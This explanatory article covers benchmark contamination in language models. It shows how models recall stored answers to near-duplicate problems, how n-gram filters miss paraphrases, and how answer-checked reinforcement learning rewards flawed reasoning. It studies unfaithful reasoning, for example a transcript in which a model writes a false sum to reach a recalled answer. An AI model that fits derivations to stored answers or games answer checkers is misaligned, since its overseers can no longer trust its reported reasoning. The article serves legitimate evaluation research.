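# Correct answers from memory: how language models match near-duplicate problems and write derivations to fit

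## A wrong derivation that ends in the right answer

A large language model may solve a mathematics or programming problem by working out the answer from the problem as stated. It may instead use recall, producing the answer from memory because its training data contained the same problem or a very similar one, and then write steps that appear to lead to that answer. The presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data is called contamination. Recall matters because developers often measure and train models with programs that check only the final answer, which is the same whether the model solved the problem or recalled the result. A high score may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will do on unpublished problems.

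A language model is a neural network that continues text. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model learns to predict tokens during pretraining, when an algorithm goes through a large collection of documents, the corpus, and adjusts the network's numerical weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Learning how to solve a kind of problem improves these predictions, but so does storing a particular solution, especially one that appears on many pages, and no step in pretraining favours methods over stored text. Much of the training that follows is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, each response receives a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-reward responses more likely.

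Most current models write out steps before they answer. This written reasoning, called chain of thought, helps because the model uses the earlier steps when it predicts the next one. But nothing forces each step to follow from the ones before it. The model also predicts the number after an equals sign, so that number can be wrong even when the sum on the left is written out in full.

An answer checker is a program that marks a response right or wrong based on its final answer or, for code, on test results. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for mathematics, in which fixed rules or a second language model extract the final answer, put it into a standard form and compare it with a reference answer. This method is fully automatic and takes few resources, but it does not check the reasoning.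 In reinforcement learning, the checker's result can also serve as the reward.

### The divisors of 2025

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Opus 4.5 reproduces a response whose final answer visibly does not match the written reasoning. The problem is number 7 of the second 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Let A be the set of positive divisors of 2025, and let B be a random subset of A. The probability that B is nonempty and its elements have least common multiple 2025 is m/n, in lowest terms. The task is to find m + n.

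Since 2025 = 3^4 × 5^2, each divisor is a power of 3 (five choices, from 3^0 to 3^4) times a power of 5 (three choices). That makes 15 divisors and 2^15 = 32,768 subsets. A subset has least common multiple 2025 exactly when it contains a multiple of 81 and a multiple of 25, and the single element 2025 can serve as both. The subsets that fail are easier to count:

- Twelve divisors are not multiples of 81, so 2^12 = 4,096 subsets contain no multiple of 81.
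- Ten divisors are not multiples of 25, so 2^10 = 1,024 subsets contain no multiple of 25.
- Eight divisors are multiples of neither, so 2^8 = 256 subsets fail on both counts. Subtracting the two groups above removes these subsets twice, and the calculation has to add them back once.

The number of qualifying subsets is therefore 32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904. Subtracting overlapping groups and adding back the overlap is called inclusion–exclusion. The fraction 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128, so the answer is 109 + 128 = 237. AoPS Wiki's *2025 AIME II Problems/Problem 7*, a page on a community site for competition mathematics, gives this solution and two others, all ending in 237.

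Claude Opus 4.5 set out nearly the same calculation. Its thinking section contained only the factorisation of 2025, and the working was in the response. The model swapped two of the counts, giving 2^10 for the subsets without a multiple of 81 and 2^12 for those without a multiple of 25. The swap does not change the total, and the model arrived at 27,904. It then subtracted 1 for the empty set, which the count had already excluded because the empty set has no multiple of 81 or 25. LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2025 AIME II Problem 7*, a solution on a competition-training site, notes in a parenthesis that a subset with the required least common multiple is automatically nonempty. The word "nonempty" in the problem is therefore redundant and makes this mistake easy.

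The model now had 27,903/32,768. It correctly verified that the fraction was in lowest terms, then wrote that 27,903 + 32,768 equals 237. The true sum is 60,671.

This is hard to explain as a slip in addition, because no misplaced digit turns 60,671 into 237. The written working could have reached the right answer only by cancelling 256 from both numbers, and the subtraction had made that impossible, because its result, 27,903, is odd and shares no factor with a power of two. AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the format alone could have ruled out 60,671 but could not have supplied 237. An answer checker that compares only final answers marks the response right.

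### Stored answer or silent calculation

Anthropic took the last line as a sign of memorisation. It searched the corpus and found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-generated answers that its text filters had missed. The corpus included public web pages up to May 2025, late enough to include discussion of that year's competition. Anthropic did not report whether problem 7 itself was among the documents it found. It warned that contamination may have inflated the model's average score of 92.77% on AIME 2025 without tools.

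The model could instead have computed 237 without writing out the steps, since a network does a great deal of calculation between tokens that need not appear in its text. The response contained the correct count, 27,904, from which two short steps lead to 237. The model could have carried out those steps silently while its written derivation went wrong over the empty set. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes models that sometimes answer school-level word problems correctly with no written reasoning, which could reflect either hidden computation or exposure to the problems in training. The paper's test for recall is to edit the question. If the edit changes the meaning and the model still gives the old answer, it was probably recalling it. Anthropic published no such edit of the divisor problem, so the transcript alone does not show whether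 the model recalled 237 or computed it.

Other observations from Anthropic make recall a more likely explanation. The company saw unfaithful reasoning of this kind on roughly 1% of the science and mathematics questions used in training Claude Opus 4.5. Typically the model confidently reached one answer in its reasoning and then gave a different one. Anthropic's best explanation was that the model recognised particular training problems.

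A case from the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, is harder to explain by silent calculation. In an extract Anthropic published, the model correctly works out the area of a triangle as 24 but keeps writing 48, and gives 48 as its final boxed answer. A hidden but correct calculation would have produced 24. The training data had the wrong reference answer for this problem, and the model had earned more reward for 48 during training. Anthropic traced the answer to internal activity favouring "48" that was already present during the problem statement.

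In that case, reward had reinforced the answer, whereas 237 could have come straight from web pages. The case still shows that a stored answer can override a correct derivation in a closely related model. Given this and the AIME material in the corpus, recall is the likelier explanation for the divisor transcript, though silent calculation remains possible.

### Four routes to a correct answer

The divisor transcript is easy to diagnose because the error in its working is obvious. Many recalled answers come with better working, and some correct answers that draw on memory involve no fault. It helps to distinguish four routes to a correct answer, since an answer checker gives all four the same mark.

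| Route | What the model draws on | What the written steps look like |
|---|---|---|
| General method | A procedure that works across a whole family of problems | Valid, and still valid when the numbers change |
| Recalled answer | A stored final answer, with a derivation fitted to it | Often a gap, an error or a sudden jump |
| Recalled solution | A stored worked solution, steps included | Possibly valid from first line to last |
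| Remembered technique | A stored idea, which the model applies to a new case | Valid if the idea suits the case |

For the divisor problem, a general method fits in one formula. If a number has the form p^a × q^b, with p and q different primes and both exponents at least 1, the subsets of its divisors that have the number itself as least common multiple total

2^((a+1)(b+1)) − 2^(a(b+1)) − 2^((a+1)b) + 2^(ab).

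With a = 4 and b = 2, this gives 27,904. For 675 = 3^3 × 5^2, it gives 4,096 − 512 − 256 + 64 = 3,392 of the 4,096 subsets, so the probability is 53/64 and the answer is 117. A model that knows the method can solve the problem for 675 as easily as for 2025, but having only the number 237 stored doesn't help with 675.

When a model recalls an answer and tries to write a derivation to fit it, flaws in the derivation can reveal the recall. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a small open model, Qwen3-4B, after reinforcement learning that gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Human annotators read the responses that ended in correct answers and found a recurring pattern, the "Miracle Step", in which the right result abruptly follows broken or disconnected working. One problem asked for all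 pairs of functions f and g that satisfy a certain equation. The model tried two pairs, both of which failed, then wrote down f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 without deriving them. It checked the case n = 1 and declared the pair the only solution. The pair is correct, but a student trying simple functions might also find it, so a single jump of this kind is weak evidence that the model had memorized the answer.

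The same researchers therefore made the model answer without written steps and collected its 64 most probable answers to each problem. Depending on the benchmark, the correct answer appeared in that list for 33% to 73% of problems. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced Miracle Steps, and 63% for those where it had reached the right answer through other faulty reasoning. Blind guessing cannot account for this, because 64 different guesses among the thousand possible AIME answers would include the correct one 6.4% of the time. The competition-level problems were also hard for the model, which solved fewer than 20% of them on a first attempt even with written reasoning. But some correct answers in the lists could have come from partial calculation or educated estimates, and Mang and colleagues describe the link between Miracle Steps and memorisation as correlational.

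Recalled solutions are more troublesome, because they may contain no broken step. Suppose Claude Opus 4.5 had reproduced the inclusion–exclusion solution from the AoPS page, down to 109/128 and 237. A reader who checked every line would have found no errors. This check tests only whether each step follows from the ones before it, so a valid proof passes whether it was copied or discovered. That is enough for a user who wants only the answer to that problem, but it does not show that the model could have produced the solution without having seen it before, which is what a test of problem-solving ability is supposed to establish.

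Studies of flawed reasoning also miss recalled solutions. Wang and colleagues define a false positive as a correct final answer that rests on flawed reasoning, and their annotators looked for jumps in reasoning, logical errors, miscalculations and misread concepts. A faithfully recalled solution has none of these flaws and counts as a genuine success, so a low rate of false positives doesn't show that recall is rare.

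Detecting a recalled solution requires evidence from outside the solution, such as whether the model can complete a problem when part of it is withheld. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another open model, could complete more than half of the questions in MATH-500, a widely used test set, when given only the first 60% of each. This is strong evidence that the model had stored the text of those questions, because a general method for solving problems would not supply the missing words. It does not show how much of each solution the model had also stored.

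*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted the sentence that asks the question and left the rest of the problem in place. Models still gave the expected answer 20% to 40% of the time, and in the correct cases that the researchers examined, the reasoning was identical to the reasoning for the complete problem. The models may have recalled the solutions, or they may have guessed the question and solved the problem in the usual way, since a word problem that lists prices and quantities often has one obvious question.

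A model may also have stored both the answer and the steps, and it is then unclear which one triggers recall of the other. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) examines whether recall is anchored to the final answer or to the reasoning chain. A model anchored to the answer can contradict its own working, as in the divisor transcript, while one anchored to the chain can apply a familiar solution to a problem where it no longer works.

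When a model uses a **remembered technique**, by contrast, it does work from the problem as stated. People learn mathematics in much the same way. A student meets inclusion–exclusion in an exercise about how many pupils play football or tennis, practises it, and later sees that it will also count sets of divisors. The student has remembered the idea rather than the answer, and still has to recognise that it fits and decide which groups to subtract.

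The boundary with recalled solutions is not sharp. A model that has stored the worked solution for 2025 might handle 675 by putting new exponents into the old lines, with very little recognition involved. That would not work for 2024, which equals 2^3 × 11 × 23. With three primes, the count needs seven correction terms instead of three, so the stored four-term expression gives the wrong total and the model has to rebuild the calculation from the idea behind it.

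## How near-duplicates enter training data and why filters miss them

A popular test problem soon exists in many versions. After a competition, people post the problems on forums, translate them, adapt them for worksheets and write up solutions, and web crawlers collect the results. Other duplicates arise independently of the test. For example, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) may ask for a function that computes the volume of a sphere, which is also an exercise in many programming courses.

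Deleting the original questions therefore does not end contamination. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, solution fragments, discussions and model-written examples may stay in the data and still lead a model to the right answer. The AIME material that Anthropic found after running its filters, described in the previous section, was of this kind.

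### One problem written three ways

The problem about the divisors of 2025 shows how much a duplicate can differ from its original. An **exact duplicate**, such as a copy of the competition's text on a web page, repeats the test problem word for word, apart from formatting.

A **near-duplicate** matches the test problem except for small changes in wording, numbers or format. For instance:

> Let S be the set of all positive divisors of 2025, and choose a subset T of S at random. With probability p/q, in lowest terms, T is nonempty and its elements have least common multiple 2025. Find p + q.

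A **semantic duplicate** shares the logical core of the test problem but little or none of its wording:

> Fifteen lamps stand in a grid of five rows and three columns. Each is on or off with equal probability, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one lamp is on in the top row and at least one in the right-hand column is p/q, in lowest terms. Find p + q.

The lamp problem is the divisor problem in different words. Each divisor of 2025 has the form 3^i × 5^j, with i from 0 to 4 and j from 0 to 2, so the 15 divisors fill a grid of the same shape as the lamps. The multiples of 81 form the top row, the multiples of 25 form the right-hand column, and 2025 is in the corner they share. A lit lamp corresponds to a divisor in the subset, so the answer is again 237.

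A model that has stored the near-duplicate can produce 237 by matching the text, but if it has stored only the lamp problem, it must first identify that the divisors form a grid. The more a semantic duplicate differs from the test problem, the more its use resembles applying a remembered technique.

### What the standard filters compare

Developers call the removal of test problems from training data decontamination, and most of their methods compare strings of text. The commonest unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a training corpus translated into 36 languages, traces the practice to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020. *MixtureVitae* (2025), on another open dataset, sets out how to prepare a 13-gram filter:

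1. Put the test problems into a uniform format, with lower-case letters and standard characters, and drop very common words.
2. List every run of 13 consecutive words, leaving out boilerplate such as exam instructions.
3. Strike from the list any run that also occurs in the benchmark's own practice problems, so that only text specific to the test remains.

A program then splits each training document into 13-grams in the same way and looks for them in the list. The software behind *MultiSynt/MT* removes whatever matches. For GPT-4, OpenAI instead looked for a matching string of 50 characters.

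Anthropic used several methods to filter benchmark material out of the training data for Claude Opus 4.5. It dropped documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For longer test items, it compared sequences of 20 tokens and dropped any document with more than 40% overlap. It also removed documents containing a canary string, an arbitrary sequence of characters that some benchmark authors put in their files to mark them as unsuitable for training.

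The divisor problem shows what these rules miss. Its text has about 55 words, and so 43 overlapping 13-grams (ignoring, for simplicity, the removal of common words). Suppose someone changes only the letters, writing S and T for A and B, and p and q for m and n. The longest unchanged stretch is then 18 words, including the 13-gram "nonempty set with the property that the least common multiple of its elements". The 13-gram filter and the 50-character match both catch this version. The 40% rule does not, because the renaming leaves hardly any 20-token sequence unchanged.

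All three filters miss the near-duplicate above. The longest run of words it shares with the original is "be the set of", and the longest shared string of characters is only slightly longer than "least common multiple". Even lighter editing would defeat the 13-gram filter, because changing every thirteenth word, four words in all, leaves no 13-gram intact. The lamp problem shares only a few stock words with the original.

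A filter could look for shorter runs of matching words, but it would then remove a lot of harmless text, since any lesson on least common multiples repeats the same phrases. Canary strings avoid that trade-off, but they work only if whoever copies a problem also copies the string, and someone who restates a problem from memory will not.

The benefit of removing the matches that standard filters do find is also unclear. *MultiSynt/MT* compares training on filtered and unfiltered English documents, and the two learning curves do not differ consistently. The flagged documents may have been too few to matter, or duplicates that the filter could not detect may have remained in both versions.

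### Searching a corpus by meaning

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom check what the filters missed. The Allen Institute for AI did publish the data for its Olmo 3 models. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data (used in every stage after pretraining) and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text altogether.

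Their search compared the meaning of texts instead of their wording. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, based on the angle between them. For each test problem, the researchers took 100 candidates per dataset from the 0.1% of training texts with the highest similarity, and a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each was a duplicate. The stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

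The search covered two programming benchmarks in depth, MBPP (short Python tasks for beginners) and CodeForces (problems from programming contests). Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate in the data.

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the judge's errors. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. It did worse when the training text posed a broader problem that included the test problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of non-duplicates.

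Spiesberger and colleagues call their totals lower bounds because the judge missed real duplicates and the search left out most of the pretraining data. False alarms, however, would raise the totals. If the judge wrongly flagged only 3% of candidates, with independent errors, then at 100 candidates per problem about 95% of problems with no duplicate would still receive one by mistake, unless the second model caught it. This hardly affects the result for MBPP, where the closest match alone was a duplicate for about 90% of problems. For CodeForces, the closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4%, so the total of 75.9% depends much more on the judge. In its favour, the judge flagged no unrelated CodeForces pairs in a small hand-labelled sample.

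The definition of a duplicate matters more than the error rate. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. Of the confirmed pairs they classified, 63.2% for CodeForces and 42.9% for MBPP had different problem statements but the same algorithm. One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The two tasks are the same if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but a programmer would deserve credit for seeing this. So 76% is not the share of CodeForces problems whose solutions a model could recite.

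Other pairs are much closer. For the MBPP task on the volume of a sphere, the search found a one-line function in another programming language. The function takes the right approach but appears to contain a bug. In C and related languages, 4/3 divides whole numbers and gives 1, so the function would return too small a volume.

The researchers then ran published filters on the confirmed pairs.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
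|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Anthropic's filters (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data, which probably removed many of the easier cases before the search began. The same filters would presumably remove a larger share from a raw corpus. The comparison still shows that a second pass with a similar method would achieve little.

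Some contamination occurs simply because no one runs a filter on the right dataset against the right benchmark. The reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3 contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test problems in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reported scores. Any standard filter should catch such copies. The team has since corrected the error.

### Filters that compare meaning

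The same combination of embeddings and a judge can serve as a filter. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models from the chip maker Nvidia, describes a filter that shortlists training texts by shared n-grams and embedding similarity. Claude Opus 4.6 then compares each text with the test question and rates how unfair an advantage training on that text would give. Nvidia removes the texts with the highest ratings.

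Nvidia tested the filter on more than 10,000 altered questions from two benchmarks, with changes ranging from typing errors to translation. N-gram overlap alone found about a quarter of them. The judge found 87.5% of the altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. It wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions. The whole filter found over 90% of paraphrases but only 65% to 74% of questions that a model had rewritten in more abstract terms, the type of change closest to the lamp problem.

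The filter removed 20,671 samples from Nvidia's real post-training data, about 0.09% of the total. A quarter of the problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 had a match. Some had been translated into Chinese and reworded to ask for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, which is how the AIME turns a fraction into a whole number. An English n-gram filter cannot find these.

This is a large improvement, but it has two limits. First, the judge sees only pairs shortlisted by measures that need less compute, so a duplicate that looks unlike its original may never reach it. Second, measuring similarity doesn't settle what to remove. Nvidia's instructions count a training problem as contamination if it uses the same method as the test question with different numbers. By that standard, the divisor problem for 675 could count as contamination of the problem for 2025, although it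 is also a sensible exercise for learning inclusion–exclusion. A developer has to decide how much help from practice is unfair.

### Gains on problems with no duplicate

To see how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, training the finished model further on a small dataset. They split each benchmark in half, trained on duplicates of one half and tested the model on the original problems of both. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied written reasoning for the training examples. They also tested Olmo 3 on a control benchmark, a different test meant to draw on related skills. They call it shallow generalisation when training on duplicates of some problems improves scores on the rest of the benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

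Besides MBPP and ZebraLogic, the researchers used 250 murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark. A program builds each mystery from a tree of facts about two suspects, covering means, motive and opportunity, and a language model turns the tree into a long story. The researchers made semantic duplicates by generating new stories from the same trees, sometimes after changing branches that did not affect the solution. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with one representative type of semantic duplicate for each benchmark.

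| Benchmark | Training texts | Before | Duplicated half, after | Held-out half, after | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3, 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
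| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whichever kind of duplicate the model trained on. The model must have learned something that applies across the benchmark, because recalling answers cannot explain the gain on the held-out half. The added training texts did not name the culprit in any held-out mystery, and knowing who committed one murder does not help with another that has different suspects and evidence. Since one program built all the mysteries, the model may have learned which kinds of fact decide the case and which are distractions.

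This argument requires that the model had not already trained on the held-out problems or duplicates of them, and only MuSR comes close to meeting that condition. The researchers found no MuSR problems in the Olmo data they searched. But Olmo 3 had already trained on many ZebraLogic puzzles and on semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem, so fine-tuning could have made it better at retrieving solutions it had already stored.

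A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. Among the 0.1% of training texts most similar to a given MBPP problem, 40% were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training texts. To apply that rate to MuSR, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, three base models (models that have had only pretraining) scored 10 to 11 points higher on the held-out mysteries than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model's score fell late in training.

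The rate is realistic for MBPP, whose elementary tasks are common, but it may be too high for long, unusual mysteries. Duplicates also made up 5% of the training set because the researchers duplicated all 125 mysteries at once.

The runs with exact duplicates help separate recall from learning. After ten passes, Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 100% of the duplicated mysteries correctly and 75.0% of the held-out ones. With clean data, it scored 62.3% and 63.3% on the same two halves. The model gained about 12 points on the held-out mysteries without having stored their answers. The further 25 points on the duplicated half probably reflect recall. With semantic duplicates, it scored 77.6% and 74.7%, so nearly all of the benefit extended to the whole benchmark.

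The evidence that such gains don't extend beyond the benchmark is weaker. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of detective stories, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%. With a score so close to chance, a modest improvement in the underlying skill would probably not show up. The control for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. HumanEval, a set of Python tasks like MBPP, was the best match of the three, and training on semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks did raise the HumanEval score, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The MBPP training solutions had an explanatory comment above each line of code, which may have taught the model something about programming in general.

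The researchers also trained on the non-duplicate corpus texts most similar to the test problems and found no substantial gain. They conclude that similarity of topic is not enough. For MuSR, however, even the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and none resembled its mysteries. New mysteries from the same program, based on unrelated trees, would be a better comparison, because a duplicate of one mystery gives a model practice on the same kind of puzzle as a held-out mystery.

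### Tracing answers back to documents

Fine-tuning experiments show what added documents can do, but not which documents a model drew on for a particular answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for those documents and found evidence against a general recall account. In principle one could remove a document, retrain the model and see how its response changes. Since nobody can do this for millions of documents, the researchers used influence functions, which estimate the effect from the trained model:

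influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, L(x, θ) for its prediction error on the document, and f for the log-probability of the response. The vector −H⁻¹∇L is the estimated change in the weights if the document had counted slightly more in training. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective, accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains that change. Multiplying the vector by ∇f shows whether the change would have made the response more or less likely.

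The researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. A partial search of documents outside the top 500 did find results of individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers were not simply missing from the data.

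Documents that influenced answers to the mathematical questions tended to show procedures. For all 20 slope questions on the larger model, and 16 of 20 on the smaller, the 100 most influential documents included code or equations for calculating a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers, as expected if the models had learned the formula.

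The study sampled only 5 million documents, a small part of the pretraining data, so it could have missed rare but influential documents that contained the exact answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant and had such consistent influence across questions. The influence calculation also left out fine-tuning data and part of the network, and the mathematical questions covered only simple tasks that the models could already do reliably.

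*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that pretraining on sequences generated by explicit algorithms improves particular kinds of algorithmic reasoning. This shows that models can learn reusable procedures from such data, but not how often they use those procedures when they could also recall a memorized answer.

These results are compatible with a model recalling the answer to a competition problem. Slope questions appear in training data with many different numbers, so learning the formula improves far more predictions than storing any single answer could. The AIME problem about 2025 appears repeatedly with the same numbers and the same result, so storing 237 improves the prediction each time. Ruis and colleagues accept that a model can overfit to contaminated data if it appears often enough.

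Their findings also fit with shallow generalisation. Documents that influenced one slope question generally had no matching influence on arithmetic or equations, so what the models had learned carried over to new numbers within a task, with little sign that it carried over to other tasks. Such a narrow procedure would still be a general method within its own family of problems, and it would raise the score on every benchmark problem from that family, whether or not the training data contained a duplicate.

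## What training on checked answers rewards

Pretraining can leave a model with two ways to answer the same problem: a stored result and a procedure for working it out. Reinforcement learning then changes how often the model uses each. In answer-checked training, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an answer checker:

r = 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer, and r = 0 otherwise.

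The written reasoning does not appear in this formula. It affects the reward only through the answer it ends in.

### Two responses with the same reward

Suppose a model in training gets the problem about the divisors of 2025, and the software samples eight responses. Six end in wrong answers. One counts 27,904 subsets, reduces 27,904/32,768 to 109/128 and gives 237. The last repeats the mistake from the Claude Opus 4.5 transcript, reaches 27,903/32,768 and writes 237 anyway. The checker gives these two responses a reward of 1.

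A widely used training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the others in the group. The result is called the advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Both correct responses have an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. The algorithm makes every token of a response more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. It therefore reinforces the false sum 27,903 + 32,768 = 237 along with the rest of that response.

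Training may even reinforce the recalled answer more strongly than the derived one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* uses a version of GRPO that divides each response's contribution by its length. If the derivation takes 400 tokens and the recalled response takes 100, each token of the recalled response gets four times the weight.

Success rates matter more over a long training run. Suppose a model derives its answer in 70% of its responses to a set of problems and is right in 40% of those. In the other 30% it recalls an answer and is right 90% of the time. The average reward is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55. Derivations earn 0.15 less than this on average and recalled answers earn 0.35 more, so training shifts the model towards recall. On problems the model has never seen, recall almost always fails, so training shifts it towards derivation. Which habit the training strengthens therefore depends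 on how many of the problems the model has already memorized.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, express the weakness in a formula. Let α be the probability that the model reasons validly, and ε the probability that invalid reasoning still ends in the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, then

expected reward = α + ε(1 − α) = (1 − ε)α + ε.

The researchers treat ε as small because they have lucky coincidences in mind, but recall can make it large. With ε = 0.05, raising α by 10 percentage points raises the expected reward by 9.5 points, but with ε = 0.9, the same improvement in reasoning raises it by only 1 point. Once a model can reliably recall the answer to a problem, better reasoning about that problem adds almost nothing to the expected reward.

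Correct answers often come with flawed reasoning. Ye and colleagues took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and had Claude judge the reasoning. Claude found flaws in 26.28% of the responses with correct answers.

Many of these flaws have nothing to do with memory. In one problem from the paper, four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has the wrong weight. The task is to find the smallest number of weighings that identifies it. The model first weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins, which reveals little because 3 grams should not balance 8 anyway. It still correctly concludes that two weighings are enough. (One scheme that works is to weigh 1 and 2 against 3, then 2 and 3 against 5.) A model could easily guess an answer as small as 2, and the reward reinforces a lucky guess just as it does a recalled answer.

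### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If a model already holds the answers, training might bring them out without any information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found what looks like this effect when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by about 29 percentage points, rewarding agreement with the model's own most common answer by about 27, rewarding agreement with wrong answers by about 24, and rewarding responses at random by about 21.

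The same procedures did little or nothing for Llama3.1-8B, an open model of similar size from Meta. The gains must therefore depend on something particular to Qwen, possibly contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tests this explanation against another, that Qwen is better at mathematics and can benefit even from a poor training signal.

Its researchers first repeated the MATH-500 experiment with three misleading rewards:

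- The random reward was 1 with probability one half, whatever the response.
- The inverted reward was 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones.
- The third reward was 1 only if the response matched a particular wrong answer, the one the model itself gave most often.

Random rewards and rewards for the common wrong answer again raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy noticeably. They either had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy or lowered it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version of the Qwen model already trained further on dialogue, also gained little. Contamination alone doesn't easily explain this last result, because the two Qwen models share the same pretraining. The result suggests that some of the base model's gain came from learning how to respond, which the instruct version could already do.

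### Finishing a question from its first words

To find out whether Qwen had seen the test, the researchers cut each question off after 40%, 60% or 80% of its text and let the model continue. They measured how often it restored the missing words exactly and how often its continuation contained the correct answer to the original question.

One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n greater than 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. The researchers gave the models only its opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, worked through it and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B completed the opening as a different question, about numbers with a certain set of divisors, and answered that.

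The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 40% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 60% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 40% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 36.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
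| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

AMC is a set of 83 problems from another American school competition. AIME 2025 and this edition of LiveMathBench were too recent for Qwen2.5 to have trained on them, and its completion rate on both fell to zero. So the high rates on older tests can't come from a general ability to guess how maths questions end. But a model hasn't necessarily memorised a benchmark just because it is old. Qwen could complete almost none of Minerva Math, which dates from 2022.

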